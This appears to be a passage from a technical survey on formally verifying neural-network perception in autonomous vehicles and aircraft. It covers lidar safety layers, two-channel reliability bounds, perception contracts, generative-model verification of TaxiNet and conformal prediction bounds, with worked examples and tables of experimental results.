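The proof covers only the step that separates ground from obstacles. Depth Clustering then groups the points into objects and filters out noise, and the model does not establish whether those steps could remove a real obstacle.

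### Three constraints and a speed limit

The theorem also depends on three constraints:

- **C1:** Every beam that hits something solid within range produces a usable return from the first thing it hits. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can violate this, as can very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces.
- **C2:** The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam. With Waymo's lidar, this means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
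- **C3:** At least one beam reaches the ground in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm assumes that the lowest point in each column is road. On Waymo's cars, the first ground return from the roof lidar is 6.7 metres away, so other sensors have to cover anything closer.

If the constraints hold, the detection range sets a safe speed. A car travelling at speed $v$ covers $vL$ metres during a delay of $L$ seconds and then $v^2/2a$ metres while braking at $a$ metres per second squared. Setting the sum equal to the available distance $D$ and solving for $v$ gives

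$$v_{max}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

With a range of 75 metres, a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the speed limit is $\sqrt{9+900}-3$, or about 27 metres per second. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues suggest dividing the range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog.

| Air | Range (m) | Speed limit (m/s) | Speed limit (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 | 27 | 98 |
| Haze | 7.5 | 7 | 25 |
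| Dense fog | 0.75 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In dense fog the formula would still return 1.2 metres per second, but no beam from the roof lidar would reach the road within range, so C3 would fail and the theorem would no longer apply. Even in haze, the roof lidar could detect obstacles only between 6.7 and 7.5 metres away, a stretch the car crosses in little more than a tenth of a second at the speed limit.

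The rule of thumb is probably too pessimistic. It accounts only for light that the air absorbs or scatters, whereas a lidar's range is limited even in clear air because the returning light spreads out. The car also has to know the lidar's current range to apply the right limit, and Bansal and colleagues leave that measurement to other work.

### Tests with Waymo data and injected faults

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the algorithm misses real obstacles by running it on 16 clear-weather scenes picked at random from Waymo's public dataset.

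| Step | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| All labelled obstacles | 98,224 |
| Left after removing those closer than the first ground return | 93,030 |
| Of these, posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Detected according to the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses, inspected by hand | 163 |

The researchers concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. In 153 of the apparent misses, they decided the human-drawn box was larger than the object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, all of the same vehicle in successive frames, the algorithm had split the vehicle into several boxes.

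The test found no misses among 7,565 obstacles. If those were independent cases, the miss rate would be below about 0.04 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the same vehicles appear in frame after frame, so the evidence is weaker. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves, and the test left out bad weather and the 5,194 closest obstacles.

The second test was a simulation in which a car started at 5 to 40 metres per second, 10 to 100 metres behind a stationary vehicle. The researchers deleted that vehicle from the mission layer's output. For comparison, they also simulated the mission layer alone without any fault, and a car that braked from the start. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

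The calculated speed limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). At starting speeds below it, the safety layer avoided every collision that immediate braking avoided. Above it, the safety layer had more collisions than the car that braked immediately, as the theory allows. However, only three of the eight starting speeds (5, 10 and 15 metres per second) were below the limit, and the obstacle was always a stationary vehicle.

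The guaranteed speed limit depends heavily on the hardware. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but it had only 32 beams, and the model could guarantee detection of a car's rear end (0.75 metres tall) only within about 21 metres. The calculation also assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the safety layer's two programs together took up to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

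### Multiplying two small probabilities

The simulations test one injected fault at a time. A safety engineer also needs to know how often both layers will fail together on the road. Multiplying their failure rates is usually wrong, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard, and that each of two detectors misses the obstacle in a tenth of those and never misses one elsewhere. Each detector then fails once in 1,000 situations. If they fail independently within the hard cases, both fail together once in 10,000 situations, a hundred times the one in a million that multiplication predicts.

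Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for backups simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Their example was Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler. Either system can shut the reactor down.

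Call the complex system A and the simple one B, and call each occasion when the system must act a demand. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. Then

$$P(\text{both fail on a demand})\le p_A\times p_B$$

Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. The bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the probability that A fails on a particular demand, so that probability can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The failure probabilities of two ordinary channels cannot be multiplied this way, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is hard and that the other may fail too.

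The bound relies on these premises:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state without the other.
- A perfect backup never fails in a way that matters for safety. A proof that it meets its written specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong.
- Perfection is a fixed property of the backup and does not vary from one demand to the next.
- The assessors know $p_A$ and $p_B$, or at least have independent beliefs about them.

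The last premise rarely holds. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and B's developers may have worked from the same ones. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, later returned to this problem of dependent beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby's own solution is to add a term $C$ for common-cause failure, in which a single fault, such as a broken shared sensor or a mistaken requirement, disables both channels:

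$$P(\text{system fails})\le C+(1-C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates in the absence of a common cause. With the values they consider plausible, $C=10^{-5}$, $P_A=10^{-3}$ and $P_B=10^{-2}$, the result is about $2\times10^{-5}$, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Making the backup a hundred times better, with $P_B=10^{-4}$, would reduce this only to about $10^{-5}$, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from common-cause failure.

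A car may have a larger $C$ than a reactor. If the learned detector and the geometric one use the same lidar, fog or a dirty lens can make both fail at once, no matter how different their software is.

### A pedestrian outside the specification

Perception Simplex guarantees that the car avoids stationary obstacles, and by extension those moving away from it. Its theorem does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The safety layer may still brake and reduce the speed of impact, but nobody has proved that it will brake in time.

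A backup that can fail on even one demand is imperfect by definition, so $p_B=1$ and the bound is $p_A$. The assessor therefore cannot take any credit for the backup, even if it stops for every parked car.

Treating demands from moving and stationary obstacles separately gives a fairer estimate. Suppose that 5 per cent of demands involve something moving into the car's path, that the learned detector misses one in 1,000 obstacles of each kind, and that the backup has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect for stationary obstacles. These figures do not include common-cause failures, which would add to the risk.

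| Demand | Share of demands | Learned detector fails | Factor for the backup | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000095 |
| Moving into the path | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00005 |

The omitted cases are 5 per cent of the demands but account for over 80 per cent of the total. If the learned detector misses one in 100 moving obstacles instead, their contribution rises to 0.0005, and even a flawless proof for stationary obstacles would not reduce it.

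Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which a monitor worked exactly as specified and still put an aircraft in danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor checked whether the data on an electronic connection were physically plausible, and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign that the connection had failed. The aircraft stalled and did roll faster than that. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor's code matched its specification would not have prevented this.

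### The cost of needless braking

Flight 903 is also an example of a safeguard that acts when it should not. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is unsafe, unlike an unnecessary shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which is expensive but safe.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate this risk separately, since a backup can be perfect at one task and poor at the other. For failures to act, they consider a one-in-1,000 probability of imperfection good enough to be useful. For needless interventions, they ask for about one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or testing has shown that such interventions are rare. The detectability model offers no such assurance, because it covers only missed obstacles and leaves out the later steps of the algorithm that reduce false detections.

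Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent computer was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and should rarely cause a false alarm.

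Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured what Perception Simplex costs in ordinary driving. In CARLA, they placed a stationary obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's own, and made the learned driving system overlook it. The car could safely drive past. They ran each version ten times:

| Version | Collisions | Runs that reached the destination | Average time (s) |
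|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 0 | 10 | 10.5 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 |
| With Perception Simplex and lane information | 0 | 7 | 15.1 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver hit it in all ten runs, and both versions with a safety layer stopped in time in all ten. However, the original safety layer also ended nine out of ten harmless trips.

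The improved version brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the accelerator for those in the next lane. It gets the lane positions from the learned system, whose outputs safety standards normally exclude from a verified layer. Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use a learned output if that output neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They rule out anything that feeds into the detector, because one fault could then make the detector miss an obstacle and also mislead the safety layer.

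Lane detection meets this condition in theory. But in the experiment, one driving model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, and an unfamiliar scene could well disturb both. If the lane detection is wrong while the obstacle detector misses an obstacle, the improved version is more likely to crash than the original. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither version guarantees safety when lane detection fails, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

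In another improvement, the safety layer sends the planner the missed obstacle's location so that it can propose a new path before the brakes come on. In a separate simulator, the car got past an obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

### Certificates for an object's pose

A system that already knows an object's exact shape can also use verified geometry without a backup detector, by checking the network's answer directly against the sensor data. Talak, Peng and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation*, do this for an object's pose (its position and orientation), which a robot needs to know before it can pick the object up.

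C-3PO receives lidar or depth-camera points from the visible part of an object. A neural network finds particular points on the object, such as the corners of a box. An optimisation step then corrects these points and fits a 3D computer model to the data. Two checks determine whether the system certifies the result.

The fit check requires every measured point to be close to the surface of the fitted model. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a mug whose handle is out of view fits the data equally well at many angles, as does a cap whose visor is hidden. The uniqueness check therefore requires that only one pose fit the visible points, up to a small tolerance.

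Let $S(X)$ be the set of all poses that could have produced the data $X$. The true pose is in this set because it produced the data. If the estimate is also in the set, and no two poses in the set are more than $\zeta$ apart, then the estimate is within $\zeta$ of the truth. This guarantee requires no assumption about the neural network, so it holds even if the network was never trained on anything like the scene.

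Talak and colleagues tested three objects that are often ambiguous:

| Object | Correct among all estimates (%) | Correct among those that fit (%) | Correct among those that pass both checks (%) | Estimates that pass both checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78 | 78 | 100 | 32 |
| Mug | 68 | 83 | 100 | 22 |
| Cracker box | 68 | 69 | 100 | 42 |

Every certified estimate was correct, but the system certified fewer than half of the estimates and rejected many correct ones. For the cap, the fit check removed no errors. The percentages are consistent with 50 tests per object, which would mean 48 certified estimates in total. With no errors in 48, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The tests also counted an estimate as correct if its average error was small, whereas the theorem limits the largest error.

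The guarantee has a gap in practice too. C-3PO checks that the pose is unique by looking for groups of points, such as those on a mug's handle, that are supposed to determine it. Proving that a group does so is hard, and Talak and colleagues chose the groups by hand. The theorem also assumes a limit on sensor noise. A follow-up, *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023), uses only fit checks, so it offers no formal guarantee.

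The method suits a warehouse robot that handles a known range of products. It would be of little use for pedestrians, who have no fixed shape to compare with the data.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

A runway has a fixed, known shape, and aviation already has rules for deciding when to trust a position estimate. Satellite navigation receivers compare signals from more satellites than they need and reject a position if the signals are inconsistent. Researchers have adapted this check to cameras. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in the image, and a program calculates the aircraft's pose from the corners' known positions on the ground. The program then projects the corners back into the image and measures how far they are from the network's marks.

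Four corners provide eight pixel coordinates, while the pose has six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation). The two extra coordinates allow a consistency test. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a case in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft pose fitted all four corners, so the error was detectable. Engineers can calculate the threshold for rejecting an image from their chosen false-alarm rate, provided the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

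Some errors pass this test. If the network shifts all four corners so that they match the view from a different position, the program calculates that wrong position and finds no disagreement. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore also calculate a protection level, a limit on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability even if there is an undetected fault. It is the smallest $\ell$ for which

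$$\sum_S P(H_S)\,P(\text{error}>\ell\text{ and the test passes}\mid H_S)\ \le\ I-P_{NM}$$

Each $H_S$ is one possible pattern of faults, such as "corner 3 is wrong" or "no corner is wrong". $I$ is the total risk the operator accepts, and $P_{NM}$ is the part of it set aside for rare combinations of faults the system does not monitor.

Without a list of fault patterns, the protection level would be infinite, because an arbitrary fault can move the estimate any distance without affecting the test. The guarantee therefore depends on engineers having listed the relevant faults and estimated how likely they are. If a network shifted all four corners together, that fault would fall outside a list of single-corner faults, and its probability would have to fit within $P_{NM}$.

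During the approach, the system compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe for landing. If the protection level is higher, the pilots or the autopilot must use other instruments. A cautious calculation makes this happen more often, so Bruvik and colleagues look for protection levels that are as tight as the accepted risk allows. Switching to another instrument is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, if the other instrument is working.

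## How does a bound on perception error become a guarantee about the whole vehicle?

The alert limit for a landing aircraft is useful only if every error below it is harmless. Whether an error is harmless depends on the controller and on how the aircraft moves, not on the camera. A one-metre error matters little in the middle of a wide runway but may matter a great deal at its edge. Engineers derive such limits from equations that describe the whole vehicle.

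### The closed loop as an equation

Let $x_t$ be the vehicle's true state at step $t$, such as its position and speed, and let $e$ be the environment, such as the light and weather. The perception system $h$ produces an estimate $y_t$, the controller $g$ turns it into a command $u_t$, and the vehicle's dynamics $f$ determine the next state:

$$y_t=h(x_t,e),\qquad u_t=g(y_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$$

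Together these give the closed loop, in the form used by Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*:

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\,g(h(x_t,e))\big)$$

Engineers usually have $f$ and $g$ as formulas or short programs that they can analyse. They can run $h$, which includes the camera and the neural networks, but they have no formula for it.

A perception contract puts a bound in place of $h$. For each true state $x$, it gives a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave. The contract has to meet two conditions for every $x$ in $R$:

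- **Conformance:** $h(x,e)\in M(x)$ for every environment $e$ in a stated range. The real perception system stays within the bound.
- **Correctness:** $f(x,g(y))\in R$ for every $y\in M(x)$. Any estimate within the bound keeps the vehicle safe.

Safety follows by a short induction. If the vehicle starts in $R$, its first estimate is within the bound by conformance, so its next state is in $R$ by correctness. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle stays in $R$. Conformance is the only fact about the network that the proof uses.

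Widening $M$ makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder. If $M(x)$ contained every possible estimate, any network would conform, but almost no controller would be safe.

### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide drives along a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. Its centre can then be at most 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane, so $R=[-0.8,\,0.8]$, with positive numbers to the right. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset, while wind pushes it up to 0.1 metres either way:

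$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.5\,y_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.1$$

To stay in the lane whatever the wind does, $x-0.5y$ must lie between −0.7 and 0.7. This gives the widest correct contract:

$$M(x)=[\,2x-1.4,\ \ 2x+1.4\,]$$

| True offset (m) | Acceptable estimates (m) | Largest error to the left (m) | Largest error to the right (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 to 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
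| 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The acceptable error depends on where the car is. In the middle of the lane, an error of a metre is harmless. At the right-hand edge, an error of 0.9 metres to the left gives an estimate of −0.1 metres, so the controller steers slightly further right. If the wind also pushes the car right, it ends up at 0.95 metres, which is 15 centimetres over the line, but if the wind pushes it left, it ends up at 0.75 metres and stays in the lane. Breaking the contract therefore removes the guarantee but does not always cause an accident.

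A real car also has a heading. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), a network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image. Software then fits curves to the markings to estimate the car's offset and its angle to the lane.

### Contracts for landing by camera

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a contract for an aircraft that lands by camera. As in the landing systems described earlier, the system estimates the aircraft's pose from points that a neural network finds on the runway. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway, or abandon the approach. The tests ran in simulation but used the actual perception code.

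The contract comes from data. The researchers sample many aircraft states and lighting conditions, and record the perception system's estimates. They fit one function to the typical estimate for each state and another to the radius that contains a chosen share of the estimates. An algorithm then refines the contract:

1. It uses reachability analysis to compute a set containing every state the aircraft could reach if each estimate could fall anywhere within the contract.
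2. If this set stays inside the corridor, the contract is correct and the algorithm stops.
3. If the set lies completely outside the corridor at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample.
4. If the set is only partly outside, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, fits a new contract and tries again.

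After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a correct contract for approaches that start at a height of 118 to 122 metres. It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1.0 is normal. It also removed conditions with nearly normal light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare hid the points the network detects. In dimmer light (0.4 to 0.6), the same sun angles helped and the estimates were reliable, so a rule based only on minimum brightness would have got both cases wrong.

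In the removed conditions, the estimates did not meet any error bound tight enough for the proof. Eight of ten simulated landings in those conditions left the corridor, though the lack of a usable bound does not prove that landing in them is always unsafe. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions stayed inside, but a sample that small is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. When Li and colleagues allowed starting heights from 100 to 140 metres, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulated approaches from it failed.

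Even in the conditions that remained, only 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates were within the contract, but the proof requires all of them to be. In the 30 successful landings, the share was 98.6 per cent. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so an average of 14 per landing broke the contract. One aircraft left the computed reachable set but stayed in the corridor. The others probably stayed inside the set because the analysis assumes the worst acceptable estimate at every step, which leaves room for an occasional larger error.

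### Using a contract when the true state is unknown

A monitor cannot check during operation whether an estimate is within the contract. To look up $M(x)$ it would need the true state $x$, and if the car knew that, it would not need to estimate it. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract's preimage, the set of all true states for which an estimate $y$ would be acceptable:

$$M^{-1}(y)=\{x : y\in M(x)\}$$

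If the perception system conforms, the true state is always in this set. Suppose a camera estimates that the car ahead is 20 metres away, and the preimage runs from 15 to 25 metres. The corrected system picks the riskiest state that is in both the preimage and $R$, which here is a gap of 15 metres. It then gives the controller the estimate that perfect perception would produce in that state, so the car brakes as if the gap were 15 metres.

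Miao and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator on a cruise control that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks (YOLO for the car ahead and LaneNet for the lane). The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The researchers had searched for weather that made the networks fail, so these results don't estimate how often such a system fails.

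The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. These 33 took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, according to the logs, the true state had been outside the preimage, so the theorem did not apply. A neural network trained on about 4,000 pairs of estimates and true states produced the preimage. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

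The results also differed by controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception networks and learned preimage, in the same weather. A controller affects which states the car reaches, and so how often the preimage is wrong. It may also affect how much harm a wrong preimage causes.

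The theorem also requires that any command that is safe in a riskier state be safe in a less risky one. Braking meets this condition, since braking hard enough for a gap of 15 metres is also enough for 25. Steering does not if risk is measured as distance from the centre of the lane, the example Miao and colleagues use to illustrate risk. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the error is at most 0.6 metres and the estimate is 0. The car could then be anywhere from 0.6 metres left to 0.6 metres right, and both ends are equally risky. If the system picks the right-hand end, it moves the car 0.3 metres to the left. If the car was really at the left-hand end, this correction takes it over the line, when it would otherwise have stayed in its lane.

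If a vehicle can wait, it can measure again. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested this on a real quadcopter that had to land within a box 10 centimetres wide. A network turns each camera estimate of the landing pad's position into a region that should contain the true position. If the region is too large to fit in the box, the quadcopter moves closer and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared with one in ten when it relied on its first estimate.

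The learned region failed to contain the true position 0.19 per cent of the time with the camera delay used in training, and 11.05 per cent of the time with the longest delay tested.

### Markov models built from a confusion matrix

Contracts suit estimates of quantities such as distance, but for a detector that reports "pedestrian" or "nothing", engineers can use error rates instead. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, takes these rates from a confusion matrix. In its example, a car must stop just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise.

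The model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each state combines the car's position and speed with what is really at the crosswalk. At every step, the confusion matrix gives the probability of each possible report, and the controller's response to that report determines the next state. A standard program then calculates the probability that the car meets the requirement.

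The matrix came from PointPillars, a lidar detector, run on the nuScenes dataset. The detector classified 63 per cent of the pedestrians correctly and missed 34 per cent. The safety of a car with this detector would depend on its controller. Suppose the car observes the crosswalk five times as it approaches. One controller stops only if all five reports are correct, because any wrong report makes it speed up again, while another stops after a single correct report.

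| How errors occur | All five reports needed | One report needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | stops 10% of the time | stops 99% of the time |
| The same in all five frames | stops 63% of the time | stops 63% of the time |

The Markov model assumes independent errors, as in the first row. Real errors often persist, so the model can be far too pessimistic about one controller and far too optimistic about another. It also leaves out tracking and assumes the pedestrian does not move.

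Reducing missed detections does not always make the car more likely to meet its requirement. A detector that reports pedestrians more readily also makes the car stop when nobody is there, which violates the second half of the requirement.

An ordinary confusion matrix also counts every pedestrian separately, although a car that has detected one member of a group will stop for all of them. The thesis therefore counts whether the detector noticed any pedestrian at a given distance. This raises the calculated probability of safety, but the detector gets credit for spotting someone far to the side even if it misses the person ahead. Dividing the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car gives a probability between the other two. All the resulting probabilities were well below the $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-9}$ that the thesis says such vehicles need.

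### TaxiNet and the generated runway

Another way to close the loop is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. The best-known test case is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow a runway centreline. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), TaxiNet uses a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

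Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a version of this system. Its equations of motion and steering rule are

$$p'=p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta'=\theta+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,\qquad \phi=-0.74\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta$$

where $v$ is 5 metres per second, $L$ is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, $\phi$ is the steering angle, and $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates. The researchers trained a generator to draw the runway as seen from a given $p$ and $\theta$. Two further inputs vary details such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, small enough for a neural-network verifier.

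They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angle over all images the generator could produce, and they then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. A cell is safe if no sequence of these moves takes the aircraft off the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway unless it starts near the edge, pointing outwards. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

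The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. To check its range, they calculated how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. This can reveal training scenes the generator fails to reproduce, but not conditions missing from the training data, such as fog or darkness. They also narrowed the range of the generator's two extra inputs because extreme values gave unrealistic images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that they also reduced the images from 200-by-360-pixel colour to 8-by-16-pixel greyscale and replaced their first generator with a simpler one.

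*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* applies the approach to emergency braking, using 32-by-32-pixel images. The earlier method from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* had left 38 per cent of the starting distances and speeds undecided. The new method decided all 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in each of the other 3,464. Most of those collisions have little to do with perception, because by the stopping-distance formula, even full braking from the first moment would be too late in nearly a third of the starting states. The verification took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

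The same work introduces a generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of those conditions. With this generator and colour images, the method has decided over 80 per cent of the cells so far.

Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and others derived a requirement for TaxiNet without modelling its images. According to Li and colleagues, their method starts from the system's safety requirement and its conventional parts, and calculates the weakest assumption about perception that is sufficient for safety. The weakest assumption rules out only errors that could break the requirement. The contract in the lane-keeping example, $2x-1.4\le y\le 2x+1.4$, is an assumption of this kind because it was derived using only the lane, the wind and the controller. Engineers can calculate such an assumption before training a network, then test different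 networks against it.

### Working back from a system requirement

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this backward step systematic. Each component has a contract, with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees that hold whenever those assumptions do. If engineers know what the whole system must guarantee and what the controller guarantees, they can calculate what the missing component must guarantee. This calculation is called the quotient because it resembles dividing a product by one of its factors.

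Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a paper on a tool for such calculations, apply it to the car at the crosswalk. Let $d$ be the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units, and let $T$ be the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. The system must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least $0.99(1-0.1d)$. The controller achieves at least $1.58\,T-0.622$, provided that $T$ is at least 0.6. The system requirement therefore holds if

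$$1.58\,T-0.622\ \ge\ 0.99(1-0.1d)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\ \ge\ 1.02-0.063\,d$$

| Distance | Required probability of correct behaviour | Required share of pedestrians recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |

At 10 units the system requirement imposes no constraint, and the 0.60 comes only from the controller's assumption. These figures illustrate the method and are far too lenient for a real car. Even so, if a unit is a metre, PointPillars, which recognised 64 per cent of pedestrians within 10 metres, would satisfy the detector's contract only at distances of about six metres or more.

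The division is exact algebra, but one of its inputs, the controller's guarantee, is based on samples. Incer and colleagues ran the Markov model for a sample of detection rates and drew a straight line below the results. There is no proof that the results stay above the line between the sampled points.

### Which step is proved?

| Method | Proved | Only tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | Any estimate within the bound keeps the vehicle safe | Real estimates stay within the bound |
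| Preimage with the riskiest state | The corrected vehicle stays safe if the preimage contains the true state | The preimage contains the true state |
| Confusion-matrix Markov model | The probability follows from the error rates | The rates match those on the road, and errors are independent |
| Generated images | The vehicle is safe for every image the generator can draw | The generator can draw whatever the camera might record |
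| Weakest assumption or quotient | A perception system that meets the requirement is good enough | A particular network meets it |

All of these proofs also assume that the equations of motion describe the real vehicle.

Testing can support the right-hand column, but the number of tests required grows quickly as the acceptable risk falls. Suppose a landing involves 1,000 estimates, and violations of the contract are independent. For a 99 per cent chance that a landing has no violation, at most about one estimate in 100,000 may break the contract. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 estimates with no violations. Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples and found violations in 7.6 per cent of them. If only one landing in a million may contain a violation, the test would require about three billion estimates, all drawn from the conditions the aircraft will meet. A wider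 contract would be violated less often, but the reachable set might leave the corridor again.

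## What do statistical guarantees add, and what do they assume?

A proof based on a perception contract holds only if the network's real errors stay within the contract's bound. In the landing tests, Li and colleagues fitted a bound and then counted how often the errors exceeded it. With conformal prediction, engineers instead choose first how often the bound may fail, and the method calculates a bound from a held-out set of errors, called the calibration data. It treats the network as a black box and does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

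### A bound from ranks

Suppose engineers measure a camera's distance error on nine separate occasions and sort the results, in metres:

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0

If nothing distinguishes the tenth occasion from the first nine, the tenth error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a 10 per cent chance of being the largest, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being at most 2.0 metres. It has a 20 per cent chance of being one of the two largest, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being at most 1.4 metres.

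For $N$ calibration errors $e_{(1)}\le\dots\le e_{(N)}$ and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the same argument gives

$$P\big(e_{\text{new}}\le e_{(k)}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,\qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With nine calibration errors and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 10, but there is no tenth error, so the only valid bound is infinite. A finite bound requires $N\ge 1/\alpha-1$, so at least 19 errors are needed for a 5 per cent failure rate and 99 for 1 per cent.

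The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the errors does not change their joint probability. Independent errors from the same conditions are exchangeable, but nine errors from clear days and a tenth from fog are not, because the one from fog is more likely to be the largest. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* that only the calibration data and the data met in use have to come from the same distribution, so the training data can differ. For example, a network trained in California and calibrated in Norway can have a valid bound in Norway.

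The 90 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If their nine errors are unusually small, the bound is too tight and fails more often. With nine independent errors and the bound set at the largest, there is a 13 per cent chance that the bound holds less than 80 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure that it holds at least 90 per cent of the time, the engineers would need 29 errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stricter guarantee, which separately limits the chance of an unlucky calibration set and requires independent data.

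### The cost of long runs

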